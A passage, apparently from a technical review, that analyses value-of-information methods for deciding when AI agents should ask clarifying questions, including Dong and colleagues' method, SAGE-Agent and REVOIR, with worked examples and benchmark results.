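The reward includes neither the stakes nor the user's time. A long card number that nobody could guess raises the reward a lot, whether or not a mistake about the card would matter. The clarifier learns to stay silent only because useless questions tend to make the request slightly less probable. Its timing doesn't depend on the stakes either, since it can ask only after the agent has used a tool. In one airline case, a customer wanted a cabin upgrade for up to $600, and the agent bought it before the clarifier asked whether the $600 was meant to cover the total cost.

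## A language model that calculates the value of each question

The clarifier trained on information gain had no number for the stakes or for the user's time. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, supply both numbers and have a program work out what each question is worth before the agent asks it. The method needs no training and runs on an ordinary language model through a series of prompts:

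1. The model gives a probability for each possible intent, meaning each thing the user might want.
2. It writes a few closed questions, such as yes/no questions. In the guessing games it writes five.
3. For each question and each intent, it predicts how a user with that intent would answer. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities of the intents gives the chance of each answer.
4. For each possible answer, the program adds the question and answer to the conversation as if the user had replied, and prompts the model for new probabilities.
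5. From these probabilities and the utilities of the possible actions, the program calculates each question's net value.
6. If the best question has a positive net value, the agent asks it and repeats the steps with the real answer. Otherwise it acts.

The one-step lookahead follows Kobalczyk and colleagues, but the program now scores questions in utility instead of bits.

### One round by hand

Suppose a user tells an agent to book a flight to London. A correct booking is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and each question costs 0.2. The model gives these probabilities:

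| | Economy | Business |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Evening | 0.36 | 0.04 |

Without asking, the agent would book a morning economy seat and have a 0.54 chance of being right. The first of the two questions it considers is "Morning or evening?" The user says "morning" with probability 0.60, and that answer raises the probability of morning economy to 0.54/0.60 = 0.90. If the user says "evening", the probability of evening economy rises to 0.36/0.40 = 0.90. The question is therefore worth 0.90 − 0.54 = 0.36, and its net value is 0.16.

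The other question is "Economy or business?" Whatever the answer, the agent would pick a morning flight and have a 0.60 chance of being right. This question is worth 0.06, less than the 0.2 penalty for asking, so the agent asks about the time instead. Once it knows the time, asking about the cabin would raise its chance of being right from 0.90 to 1. That gain of 0.10 is also less than the penalty, so the agent books an economy seat without asking.

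If a correct booking is worth 10, every value is ten times as large and the cost stays the same.

| Question | Net value if a correct booking is worth 1 | Net value if it is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Time, asked first | +0.16 | +3.4 |
| Cabin, asked first | −0.14 | +0.4 |
| Cabin, after the time | −0.10 | +0.8 |

The agent now asks both questions. An agent that asked until its confidence reached 0.85 would stop after one question in both cases.

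### Tasks and results

Dong and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. In the first, a version of 20 Questions, the agent tries to identify an animal from a list of 100, and a correct guess is worth 1. In the second, based on real conversations between doctors and patients, it picks a patient's illness from a list of 15, and a correct diagnosis is worth 10. In the third, it sees five of a user's past flight choices and predicts which of three new flights the user would prefer. The fourth is WebShop, an online shopping test, with details removed from the requests. For example, the agent might have to buy "a t-shirt" without knowing the size or color. GPT-4o rated each purchase from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the product the user wanted.

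The models were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One baseline never asked, another asked a fixed number of questions, a third left the decision to the model, and a fourth asked until the model's confidence reached a threshold. Dong and colleagues tried several question counts and thresholds, and the table shows the best baseline for each task and cost.

| Model and task | Method, cost 0.01 | Best baseline, cost 0.01 | Method, cost 0.05 | Best baseline, cost 0.05 |
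|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, animals and diagnosis | 14.14 | 14.40 | 9.07 | 8.30 |
| GPT-4.1, flights | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1, shopping | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Gemini, animals and diagnosis | 7.38 | 5.96 | 4.05 | 3.79 |
| Gemini, flights | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Gemini, shopping | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

(The figures for animals and diagnosis fit a score that adds up ten animal games and one diagnosis.)

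Dong and colleagues report that the method matches or beats the best tuned baseline in 18 of 20 conditions. In the 12 comparisons above, it is ahead in seven, tied in two and slightly behind in three, so the reported matches must include some small shortfalls. The method leads consistently on flights but not on shopping.

Better questions probably explain part of the method's lead. The method picks the best of several questions, whereas the baselines in the guessing games ask whatever question the model writes. With the method, Gemini got 55% of diagnoses right after an average of 7.6 questions. With a fixed number of questions, it got 29% right after five and 30% after ten, so stopping at a better point would hardly have helped.

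The results also don't isolate the effect of the stakes. At a cost of 0.01, GPT-4.1 asked 11.8 questions per animal and 8.1 per diagnosis, but it had 100 animals to choose from and only 15 illnesses. Changing the reward within one game would have been a cleaner test. Two example dialogues from Dong and colleagues do fit the theory. The method stops after 8 questions about an animal, while a 90% confidence threshold takes 17. It asks 13 questions about an illness, while the threshold rule stops after 9 with a wrong diagnosis.

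### What happens when questions cost more

Dong and colleagues also ran the guessing games with Gemini at five different costs, and picked the best baseline separately for each one.

| Cost per question | Best baseline | Its score | Method's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Confidence threshold of 0.9 | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | Confidence threshold of 0.9 | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
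| 0.05 | Five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | Confidence threshold of 0.5 | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

The lead of 1.36 comes from Dong and colleagues' abstract. For the same model, games and cost, their appendix gives scores of 4.05 and 3.79, a lead of only 0.26.

When the cost of asking is 0.10 or 0.20, the method does worse than a simple rule, and at 0.20 the user would be better off with an agent that never asked. A method that weighs this cost should do well here, since it only has to stop asking sooner. The explanation that follows is an inference from the published figures.

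The animal games are the likely source of the losses. Finding one of 100 equally probable animals takes at least 6.6 yes/no questions on average. At 0.20 each, those questions cost more than 1.3, while a correct guess is worth 1, so the agent should guess at once and ask questions only for the diagnosis. But Gemini asked too many questions about animals even at a cost of 0.05. According to the appendix, it asked 4.2 questions per animal and got 15% right, for an average score of 0.15 − 0.21 = −0.06. If it did as well on diagnosis at 0.20 as at 0.05, the diagnosis contributed about +3.6, and the ten animal games together lost about 4.6.

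The agent probably kept asking because it overestimated the value of its questions. A yes/no answer can at most double the chance that the best guess is right. With 100 equally probable animals, the first answer raises that chance from 0.01 to 0.02, so the question is worth 0.01, but the example dialogue gives its value as 0.26.

The overestimate could come from step 4. Suppose the agent booking the flight considers asking "Do you want a window seat?", which has no bearing on the time or the cabin. The probability of morning economy should stay at 0.54. If the model estimates 0.60 after either answer because the conversation is longer, the program values the question at 0.06. With a correct booking worth 10, that value becomes 0.6, which exceeds the 0.2 penalty for asking, so the agent asks a useless question. Higher stakes therefore magnify errors in the probabilities along with the real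 value of a question.

The revised beliefs, weighted by the chance of each answer, should average to the original belief, as in the proof of Good's theorem. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this requirement to test whether a model's starting belief predicts which way that belief will change. Dong and colleagues' method does not enforce the requirement. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) explain in *BED-LLM*, a method for choosing questions by information gain, that a language model implies different probabilities depending on whether it predicts the answer from an intent or infers the intent from an answer. Dong and colleagues use the first order for the chance of each answer and the second for the revised beliefs.

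A program could avoid this mismatch without extra prompts by using the predictions from step 3 to revise the beliefs by Bayes' rule. But it would then value the first animal question correctly, at 0.01, and stop at once. The overestimate may have made up for the shortsightedness of one-step lookahead. At a cost of 0.05, GPT-4.1 asked 11.5 questions per animal and got 74% right, for an average gain of about 0.17 per game, which a correct one-step calculation would have missed. But there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel at other costs, and GPT-4.1 hardly reacted to the cost. When the cost rose fivefold, it asked only 0.3 fewer questions per animal.

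### Is the method parameter-free?

Dong and colleagues call the method parameter-free because nobody has to tune a confidence threshold. Somebody still has to supply the utility of each result and the cost of a question, and in a single task these two numbers imply a threshold, as they did for the slides. The designer also decides how many questions the model proposes, sets a limit on how many the agent may ask, and in the guessing games provides the list of possible answers. (The paper's limitations section describes the questions as predefined, although the published prompts have the model write them.)

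These numbers have a meaning outside the program, which is an advantage. A designer who decides that a diagnosis matters ten times as much as identifying an animal can use the same cost of asking for both tasks, whereas a confidence threshold must be tuned separately for each. But the numbers have to be right, and Dong and colleagues chose their costs without measuring them on users. They also assign the same cost to the tenth question as to the first.

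The correct cost may not be the best setting. On the flight task with GPT-4.1, when questions really cost 0.05, the method scored 0.25 using that figure and 0.28 using 0.01. The calculation seems to have undervalued questions there, and a designer who noticed this might tune the cost as others tune a threshold.

### Can the model's stated probabilities be trusted?

Dong and colleagues compared the probability each model gave its top guess with how often that guess was right. Calibration was reasonable for animals and worse for diagnoses. This test doesn't check most of the probabilities the calculation uses, such as those of the other intents and those the model would assign after each possible answer. The losses at high costs probably came from the animal games, where the top guess was better calibrated.

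*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with Dong and colleagues' paper, found much larger errors in four older open models. When these models rated their own guesses in a 20 Questions game, their confidence differed from their accuracy by 48 to 68 percentage points on average. Zhang and colleagues also added an uninformative exchange, the question "Is this a valid hint?" with the answer "Yes". In a city-guessing game, this raised the probability that Qwen2.5-72B assigned to its guess being true from 52% to 67%. An error of this kind would give the window-seat question a value. However, the same exchange often lowered confidence in 20 Questions, and the confidence that models stated as a number usually changed little.

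Choudhury and colleagues filter the model's beliefs before using them. Their program has the model check each candidate against every earlier answer, drops those that conflict, and treats the rest as equally probable. GPT-4o identified 93% of animals in 20 Questions with this filter but only 25% without it, because the unfiltered model kept proposing animals that earlier answers had ruled out.

Newer models may need less help. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested recent open models on the same game in October 2026. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models broke Bayes' rule, and by the end of a game the probability they gave the right animal was at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal reasoner's. Step-by-step reasoning closed much of this gap, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

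When Filbry and colleagues asked models about related events in separate conversations, the answers usually broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dong and colleagues' program prompts the model again for each imagined answer, which is closer to using separate conversations. Asking for all the revised beliefs in one prompt might therefore make them more consistent, though nobody seems to have tested this with their program.

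### When the right intent is not on the list

Suppose the user wants to fly to London, Ontario, and all four intents on the agent's list are for London, England. The user answers "morning" and "economy". Both answers fit the list, so the agent becomes more confident with each one and ends up certain of the wrong city. Asking "England or Ontario?" would reveal the mistake, but the question's calculated value is zero because the expected answer is the same for every intent on the list. Higher stakes only multiply that value, so it stays at zero.

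Dong and colleagues' guessing games avoid this problem because the right answer is always on the list, but other researchers have run into it. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a paper on training models to ask informative questions, reports that performance depends on how well the hypotheses cover the real possibilities. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) cautions that its uncertainty estimates apply only to the scientific laws on its current list of candidates.

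A designer can reserve some probability for "something else", much as KnowNo adds an option that isn't listed. In *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (2024), whose version of 20 Questions Dong and colleagues follow, the prompt for the last few questions lists the remaining candidates and adds "or other". If a correct booking is worth 10 and the agent reserves 0.05 for a missing intent, a question that reveals that intent is worth up to 0.5, so the agent should ask it at a cost of 0.2. But step 3 requires the model to predict how the user would answer, which it can't do when the intent is unknown. Someone also has to supply the 0.05.

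The program can also refresh its list of intents after every answer, as Choudhury and colleagues do. Without being given the list of possible targets, their GPT-4o system identified 93 of 100 animals but only 64 of 100 assorted things. Refreshing works best when an answer conflicts with the intents already on the list. "Morning" does not conflict with London, England, so the model would have to add Ontario without a cue from the user. A user might mention leaving from Toronto in a free reply, but could not do so when answering a closed question. REVOIR allows open-ended questions and lets the user correct the agent afterwards.

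## SAGE-Agent: choosing questions about missing tool inputs

The program that Dong and colleagues built gets its list of intents and their probabilities from a language model, and both can be wrong. An agent that works through software tools has another source. A tool for booking flights comes with documentation that lists the inputs it needs, such as a date and a seat class, and often the values each input can take. Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, use this documentation in SAGE-Agent, which treats an unclear request as a tool call with blanks in it:

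1. A language model writes one or more tool calls that might fit the request, and leaves blank any input it can't determine.
2. The program gives each call a weight. An input with a value counts as 1, a blank with n options left counts as 1/n, and a blank that could hold any text counts as 0.0001. The weight is the product of these numbers, and the program rescales the weights to add up to 1.
3. The model writes five questions, each about one or more of the blanks.
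4. The program scores the questions. The agent asks the best one, or makes the most probable call if no question scores high enough.
5. The answer rules out some options, and the program recalculates the weights.

### Calling Alex

Suppose a user says "Call Alex". The address book lists Alex Chen, with a mobile and a work number, and Alex Ruiz, with only a mobile number. The tool needs a contact and a type of number. That makes four combinations, but Ruiz has no work number, so three calls are possible, each with a probability of 1/3.

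The program values a question by

EVPI(q) = Σₘ πₘ* − π*

Here π* is the probability of the most probable call, and πₘ* is the probability of the most probable call among those that fit answer m. "Which Alex?" has two possible answers, and the most probable call under each has a probability of 1/3, so the question is worth 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

| Question | Calls that fit each answer | Value |
|---|---|---|
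| "Which Alex?" | Chen's two numbers, or Ruiz's mobile | 1/3 |
| "Mobile or work?" | Both mobiles, or Chen's work number | 1/3 |
| "Which Alex, and which number?" | One call for each answer | 2/3 |

The agent asks the last question. If its list had only the other two, it might ask "Which Alex?" If the user answered "Ruiz", only one possible call would remain, and the agent would make it. If the user answered "Chen", two would remain, and asking about the number would then be worth 1/2. If the user had originally said "Call Alex at work", only Chen's work number would fit, and the agent would not need to ask anything. An agent that considered only the wording of the request might still have asked which Alex.

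Suri and colleagues call this value the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), but it is the value of the information from one particular question. Perfect information would be worth 1 − π*, or 2/3 here, and only the last question in the table has that value.

### A first question is free

The agent's score for a question subtracts a penalty:

Score(q) = EVPI(q) − λ · Σₐ nₐ

The sum runs over the inputs the question covers, nₐ is the number of times the agent has already asked about input a, and λ is 0.5 in the experiments. The agent stops asking when the best score falls below α · π*, where α is 0.1. It also stops when one call reaches a set probability or when it has reached its question limit.

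A first question about an input therefore carries no penalty, however busy the user is, and a question about three inputs carries the same penalty as a question about one. Only the stopping rule can keep the agent from asking. A question that would resolve all the uncertainty is worth 1 − π*, so the agent asks it when π* is below 1/(1 + α), or about 0.91. By the formula 1 − c/L, this fixed threshold is right only when a mistake is 11 times as bad as a question.

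If all the calls are equally probable, the stopping rule doesn't block any new questions. With N calls and M possible answers, a question is worth (M − 1)/N, and it only has to exceed 0.1/N. The value also rises with the number of options, whether or not the user cares about them. One of the tools that Suri and colleagues use controls a car's climate, with a fan speed from 0 to 100 and four modes such as heating and cooling. If the model leaves both blank, there are 404 possible calls. Asking about the fan speed is worth 100/404, or about 0.25, while asking about the mode is worth 3/404, or less than 0.01, even though most drivers would probably care more about the mode.

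Repeating a question, however, carries a large penalty. Suppose the agent asks "Which Alex, and which number?" and the user replies "mobile". Two possible calls remain, each with a probability of 1/2. Asking "Which Alex?" again has a value of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.5, so the net gain is zero and the agent picks one of the two and dials.

Suri and colleagues recommend setting α between 0.1 and 0.3, depending on how critical the task is. They state in their appendix that a larger α leads to more questions, but under their stopping rule it leads to fewer. At 0.3, the agent stops asking once it has a probability of 0.77. A designer who followed this advice for a critical task would make the agent more likely to proceed without asking.

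### Where the probabilities come from

The weights measure how complete a call is, not how likely the user is to want it. In the example, the three possible calls give Chen a total probability of 2/3, because Chen has two numbers. But the model could instead write two calls, one for each Alex, with the type of number left blank. Chen's call then has a weight of 1/2 and Ruiz's has a weight of 1, because Ruiz has only one number. After rescaling, Ruiz has a probability of 2/3. Neither version accounts for whom the user usually calls. Suri and colleagues mention learning from past use as future work.

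Free-text inputs distort the weights further. If the user says "Get in touch with Alex Ruiz", the model might propose a phone call with every input filled in and an email with the message left blank. The blank message reduces the email's weight to 0.0001, so the agent is almost certain that the user wants a phone call and makes it without asking.

The most serious weakness is probably that the method treats any value the model fills in as certain. If the model guesses "Alex Chen" instead of leaving the contact blank, the program won't ask about it. In the version published in July 2026, Suri, Mathur and colleagues say the method cleanly separates uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's predictions. The separation holds only if the model leaves unknown inputs blank, and language models often make them up.

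### Adding unequal losses

The score counts only the chance of making the right call, so every wrong call is equally bad. Suri and colleagues give the example of a user who says "cancel my subscription", which could mean a pause or a permanent cancellation. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that the user wants to cancel permanently. If the user only wanted a pause, canceling would lose 300 minutes' worth of saved work. If the user wanted to cancel, pausing would lose 5 minutes, because the user would have to come back and cancel. Asking the user takes 3 minutes.

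Asking is worth 0.05 by SAGE-Agent's formula, which is below 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, so the agent cancels the subscription. When the losses are included, cancelling has an expected loss of 0.05 × 300 = 15 minutes, and pausing has an expected loss of 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 minutes. Without asking, the agent should therefore pause the subscription, even though the user very probably meant to cancel it. Asking is worth 4.75 minutes, for a net value of 1.75 minutes, so the agent should ask.

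This calculation needs a utility for each call under each thing the user might have meant, which is a lot of numbers for a tool with many inputs. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, use a simpler formula:

utility = P(success) − λ · (cost of interaction) − η · P(critical error)

A critical error is an irreversible action without the required authorization, and η sets how bad it is. To learn the three quantities, the researchers saved the state of a simulated environment at 1,036 points where an agent had to choose an action. From each point, they tried every available kind of action (asking, searching, or making a reversible or irreversible change) and recorded what happened. They then trained a small model, SURE-Act, to predict the results and guide an agent.

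SURE-Act raised agents' average scores on ToolSandbox, a test of tool use over several turns, by 0.02 to 0.06. But critical errors became more common in every evaluation for which Liu and colleagues report them. Only about 4% of the recorded outcomes included a critical error, which may be too few to learn from. The recorded outcomes were also unstable, and the best action changed at 345 of 725 points when Liu and colleagues repeated the process three times.

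### Results on ClarifyBench

To test SAGE-Agent, Suri and colleagues built ClarifyBench, a set of tasks with 92 tools for editing documents, controlling a car, trading stocks, booking travel and managing files. Some requests are clear, some leave out information, and some are impossible, such as deleting a page that doesn't exist. For the ambiguous document requests, they took tool calls that had worked, removed up to three inputs, and had GPT-4o write five requests without that information. A person then picked the best one. (The paper gives a total of 716 tasks, but its counts by type add up to 652.)

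A user simulator answers the agent's questions. It has the correct tool calls and instructions to give only the information the agent asks for. It also makes an average of 2.4 follow-up requests per task. The main measure is coverage, the share of required tool calls that the agent makes with the right inputs. The table shows results for the 213 ambiguous tasks.

| Agent | Coverage, GPT-4o | Questions | Coverage, Qwen2.5-14B | Questions |
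|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent that can ask questions | 42.9% | 2.68 | 40.3% | 1.78 |
| Even-split method of Kobalczyk and colleagues | 45.6% | 3.42 | 43.0% | 2.45 |
| Prompted to reason about ambiguity first | 54.3% | 2.07 | 52.5% | 1.89 |
| Basic agent with details of the tools' inputs | 55.7% | 2.56 | 51.1% | 2.07 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 | 54.6% | 1.41 |

Suri and colleagues summarize this as 7–39% higher coverage with 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions. The coverage range is a relative gain with GPT-4o and corresponds to 4 to 17 percentage points. The 2.7 comes from the clear requests, and the highest ratio on ambiguous requests is 2.5.

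Most of the gain in coverage with GPT-4o may come from documentation of the tools' inputs, which added 13 points when given to the basic agent. SAGE-Agent's calculations added another 4. If the spreads in the paper are standard deviations across tasks, SAGE-Agent's lead over the best alternative is a little under two standard errors with GPT-4o and under one with Qwen, so chance could explain the Qwen result.

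The reduction in questions is larger and more consistent. The penalty for repetition accounts for part of it, since raising λ from 0 to 0.5 cut questions on ambiguous tasks by 18% in a smaller test, with little change in coverage. Longer questions may account for some of the rest, because the score favors asking about several inputs at once and ClarifyBench counts that as one question, even if it takes the user longer to answer.

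SAGE-Agent also asked 1.08 questions per task when the request was clear, only 0.31 fewer than when it was ambiguous. This is an improvement over the other agents, which asked over two, but an ideal agent would ask hardly any.

Tests by other researchers are less favorable. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran SAGE-Agent with two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and found no gain on ToolSandbox for either. Liu and colleagues adapted only SAGE-Agent's decision rule to their own system. The rule overrode the underlying agent at every decision point, lengthened conversations and scored 0.15 below SURE-Act.

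### Training a model to notice what is missing

Suri and colleagues also used the weights to train models to decide for themselves when to ask. They trained and tested these models on the benchmark from *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025), which measures whether a model avoids calling tools when it shouldn't. Each of its 3,652 test items gives the model a request and usually one or more tools. The model can answer directly, call a tool, ask a follow-up question or say that it can't help. A direct answer is never right, because every request needs information that the model doesn't have. Ross and colleagues created the 1,062 items where the model should ask by removing one required input from a complete request.

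When2Call therefore tests whether a model detects a missing tool input, a step that SAGE-Agent assumes works. It doesn't test whether a question is worth the interruption, because its items include no stakes and no penalty for asking.

The training method, GRPO, has the model write several responses to each request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The ordinary reward includes up to 2 points for choosing the right kind of action. The weighted version multiplies these points by p for a tool call and by 1 − p for a question, where p is the product from step 2 before rescaling. The model has to attach a draft tool call to each question so that p can be calculated. If the draft is missing only the seat class and there are three classes, p is 1/3 and a correct question earns 1.33 points. If the draft has no blanks, p is 1 and the question earns nothing. The model therefore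 learns to leave a blank for any input it needs to ask about, and to call a tool only when it has every input.

| Model and test format | Untrained | Ordinary reward | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, free response | 36.5% | 55.0% | 65.2% |
| 3B, multiple choice | 39.5% | 40.0% | 44.7% |
| 3B, most probable of four set answers | 34.5% | 38.4% | 35.9% |
| 7B, free response | 36.7% | 45.1% | 62.9% |
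| 7B, multiple choice | 39.7% | 44.9% | 46.2% |
| 7B, most probable of four set answers | 35.3% | 38.2% | 36.2% |

The headline gains are for free responses, where the 3-billion-parameter (3B) model rose from 36.5% to 65.2% and the 7B model from 36.7% to 62.9%. Before training, both did about as well as a program that always calls a tool, which would score 35.5%. Training with the ordinary reward accounts for 18.5 of the 28.7 points gained by the 3B model and 8.4 of the 26.2 gained by the 7B model, and the weighting accounts for the rest. The weighting helped much less in the other formats, and with set answers it did worse than the ordinary reward. Ross and colleagues found that set answers can understate what a trained model has learned, because it comes to prefer its own phrasing, which may explain part of the difference. Suri and colleagues report only the best of three training runs.

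Training a model to hold back can make it too cautious. When Ross and colleagues added their examples to the ordinary training of a 4B model, its accuracy on a separate test of correct tool calls fell from 57.9% to 51.7%. Training it to prefer right responses over wrong ones limited the drop, leaving accuracy at 54.0%, and raised its When2Call score from 47.8% to 69.1% without any weighting by uncertainty.

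Zhou and colleagues offer a reason why uncertainty might still belong in the reward. After ordinary GRPO training, Qwen3-4B was often as confident in its wrong decisions as in its right ones, and the overlap between the two confidence distributions rose from 34.5% to 70.2%. Their reward is based on the probability the model assigns to its responses, rather than on counts of options. It kept the overlap at 35.3% and raised When2Call accuracy from 72.5% to 80.8%. SAGE-Agent reached 73.4% with the same model and no training.

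## REVOIR: asking first or being corrected afterwards

The tests of SAGE-Agent count a wrong tool call as a failure. In practice, many users would tell the agent what it got wrong, and the agent would try again. A question is then worth less, because a correction can supply the same information later. REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues published in September 2026, includes possible corrections in its calculation. LookOut's designer had to build the possibility of an easy undo into the utilities by hand.

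REVOIR models a conversation as an assistance game and needs no training. Its calculation is close to that of Dong and colleagues. A language model lists possible intents, five in the main test, and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. The program turns these scores into probabilities. The model then generates questions and simulates how a user with each intent would answer. It also drafts a response to give now and, if the user can correct it, simulates those corrections and what it would do next. The program subtracts the costs and chooses between asking and acting, whichever has the higher value.

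A response can be partly right, so the model scores each response against every intent. The questions can be open-ended, and the model revises its list of intents every turn, so a user who wants to fly to London, Ontario, can say so even if the agent has never considered that destination. But as in Dong and colleagues' method, the calculation gives no value to discovering an intent that isn't on the list.

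Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use "value of information" for everything the agent can expect to achieve after an answer. The definition given earlier subtracts what the agent can expect if it acts now, but both definitions lead to the same decision.

### A poster for one of two concerts

Suppose a user asks an agent to make a poster for the spring concert, but there are two spring concerts. The agent assigns a probability of 0.7 that the user means the one in April and 0.3 that they mean the one in May. The right poster is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Asking a question reduces the payoff by 0.1. A correction reduces it by 0.15, because the user has to look at the wrong poster before explaining the problem.

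If the user is about to leave and will have to use whatever the agent makes, acting at once is worth 0.7. Asking first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the agent should ask.

If the user stays to look at the poster, the agent gets a second try when the first is wrong. Acting at once is now worth 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.15) = 0.955, which is more than the 0.9 for asking. The agent should therefore make the April poster without asking, since a question would always burden the user and a correction is needed only three times in ten.

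Now suppose the agent sends the poster straight to a printer, and there is money for only one print run. The user can still object, but the agent can't correct the poster. Acting at once is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.655, so once again, the agent should ask first.

| Situation | Act first | Ask first | Value of asking | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user can't reply | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
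| The user can correct the poster | 0.955 | 0.90 | 0.045 | −0.055 |
| The user can object, but too late | 0.655 | 0.90 | 0.345 | +0.245 |

In general, let k be the cost of a correction. If a correction always repairs the mistake, the agent should act first when (1 − p)k < c. This is the rule from the slides example with k in place of the stakes L. If a correction costs no more than a question, the agent never needs to ask.

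A correction is often not certain to repair the damage. If v is the probability that the user notices the mistake and the correction works, acting first is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × (v − 0.15), which is more than 0.9 only if v is above about 0.82.

### Ambiguous questions, with and without corrections

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous factual questions. One is about who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has been filmed several times. A user simulator with access to the intended version answers up to ten questions from the agent, and another language model scores the final answer from 0 to 1. The agent's first answer is final in one setting, while in the other the simulated user can reject an answer and explain in a sentence what they meant, up to five times.

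The most informative comparison is with REIGN, which is REVOIR with information gain in place of answer quality. Another baseline asks until its uncertainty falls below a set level. On GPT-5.4-mini, both gave answers about as good as REVOIR's when the first answer was final, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. They kept asking about differences between intents that hardly changed the answer, like the agent that asked whether the slides were for the rehearsal.

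The researchers published more detailed figures for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the average number of clarifications per conversation, counting both questions and corrections. Each budget is the number of words a message from the agent or the user can contain without penalty.

| Word budget (agent/user) | REVOIR, answer final | REVOIR, corrections allowed | REIGN, answer final | REIGN, corrections allowed |
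|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100/50 | 1.94 | 2.24 | 1.96 | 3.63 |
| 200/100 | 3.95 | 3.07 | 5.32 | 6.91 |
| 300/150 | 5.18 | 3.63 | 8.18 | 9.25 |
| 400/200 | 5.57 | 3.85 | 9.06 | 10.21 |

When the user could correct it, REVOIR asked about half as many questions at every budget. Total clarifications fell at six of the seven budgets but rose slightly at the smallest. Every other method that asked questions needed more clarifications in total, including ReAct, a common prompt that has the model write a line of reasoning before each action. The prompt included a reminder that the model could answer sooner and rely on corrections, but the number of questions it asked rose from 3.8 to 4.5.

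Part of REVOIR's drop may come from a shortcut in the program. It estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the probability of the most likely intent, whatever the answer contains. Suppose the agent makes a single poster that lists both concerts, which is worth 0.8 to the user either way, and the user accepts it. The program still uses a 0.3 chance of a correction followed by a perfect poster, so it adds 0.3 × 0.85 and gives acting a value of 1.055, more than any poster can be worth. The agent would therefore act, although asking is worth 0.9. The shortcut gives the right result when each answer fits one intent and is worthless for the others, as in the original example, but many answers in the test were probably partly right.

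REVOIR's measure of cost is also crude. A message within the budget has a cost of 0, and the cost then rises linearly to 1 at twice the budget. With a budget of 100 words, a question would have to be 110 words long to have a cost of 0.1. Ten short questions have a cost of 0, although most users would find them tiresome.

The gains in answer quality are small. With Llama-3.1-8B and final answers, answering at once scored 0.495. REVOIR with the smallest budget scored 0.537 after 1.94 questions, a gain of about 0.02 per question. If the inconvenience of a question to the user outweighs that gain, the agent does better to answer at once. An agent that was given the correct answer and put it in its own words scored only 0.619, so any method of asking had little room to improve the score.

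Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher when it answered directly with more than minimal reasoning than it did with any of the interactive methods tried, including REVOIR. Its answer about Santa listed the actors from four versions of the film. The scoring didn't penalize length, so an answer that covered every reading was hard to beat. Users may also want that kind of answer to a short factual question, but it doesn't work when the agent has to make a choice, such as which flight to book.

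The simulated users behaved somewhat differently from people. Nine volunteers read conversations from the test and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulator on 72 of 89 conversations. But they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers the simulator rejected, including six that conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users may therefore fail to correct some mistakes that the simulator corrects, which would make acting first less attractive than it appears in this test. REVOIR performed well with users who gave unhelpful replies, such as "I don't remember exactly," to a fifth of its clarification requests.

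Imagining so many conversations also takes computing power. With Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR used 10,600 to 21,500 tokens per conversation. ReAct used 2,600 and scored 0.541 with final answers. Running ReAct 20 times at each step and picking the best result scored 0.564, higher than REVOIR, but used 73,900 tokens.

### More reasoning, fewer questions

Reasoning at length before replying does not seem to help a language model work out when a question is worthwhile. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct on GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, the model asked for very few clarifications, and its answers improved little and unevenly. They found similar trends in other reasoning models. They suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to check whether they have understood the request.

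Tests on programming tasks support the same conclusion. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) finds that thinking before answering can improve a model's code but doesn't lead it to ask more questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer questions with thinking turned on, and nearly all the models asked fewer than the tasks required.

Other evidence points the opposite way. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) tests agents that research a question online. Raising the reasoning effort of Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro from medium to high improved its score for detecting ambiguity by 9 points. Search results can show an agent that two people share a name, and more reasoning may help it notice. A model answering from memory has no search results to show this. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) reports that newer reasoning models asked more questions than older models without reasoning. However,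 the two generations differ in much more than how long they reason. Older models also asked more when a prompt told them to reason step by step.

So more reasoning doesn't reliably lead to fewer questions or to good ones. Even at high effort, Doubao's accuracy in the search test stayed below 45%.

### Making breakfast to someone's taste

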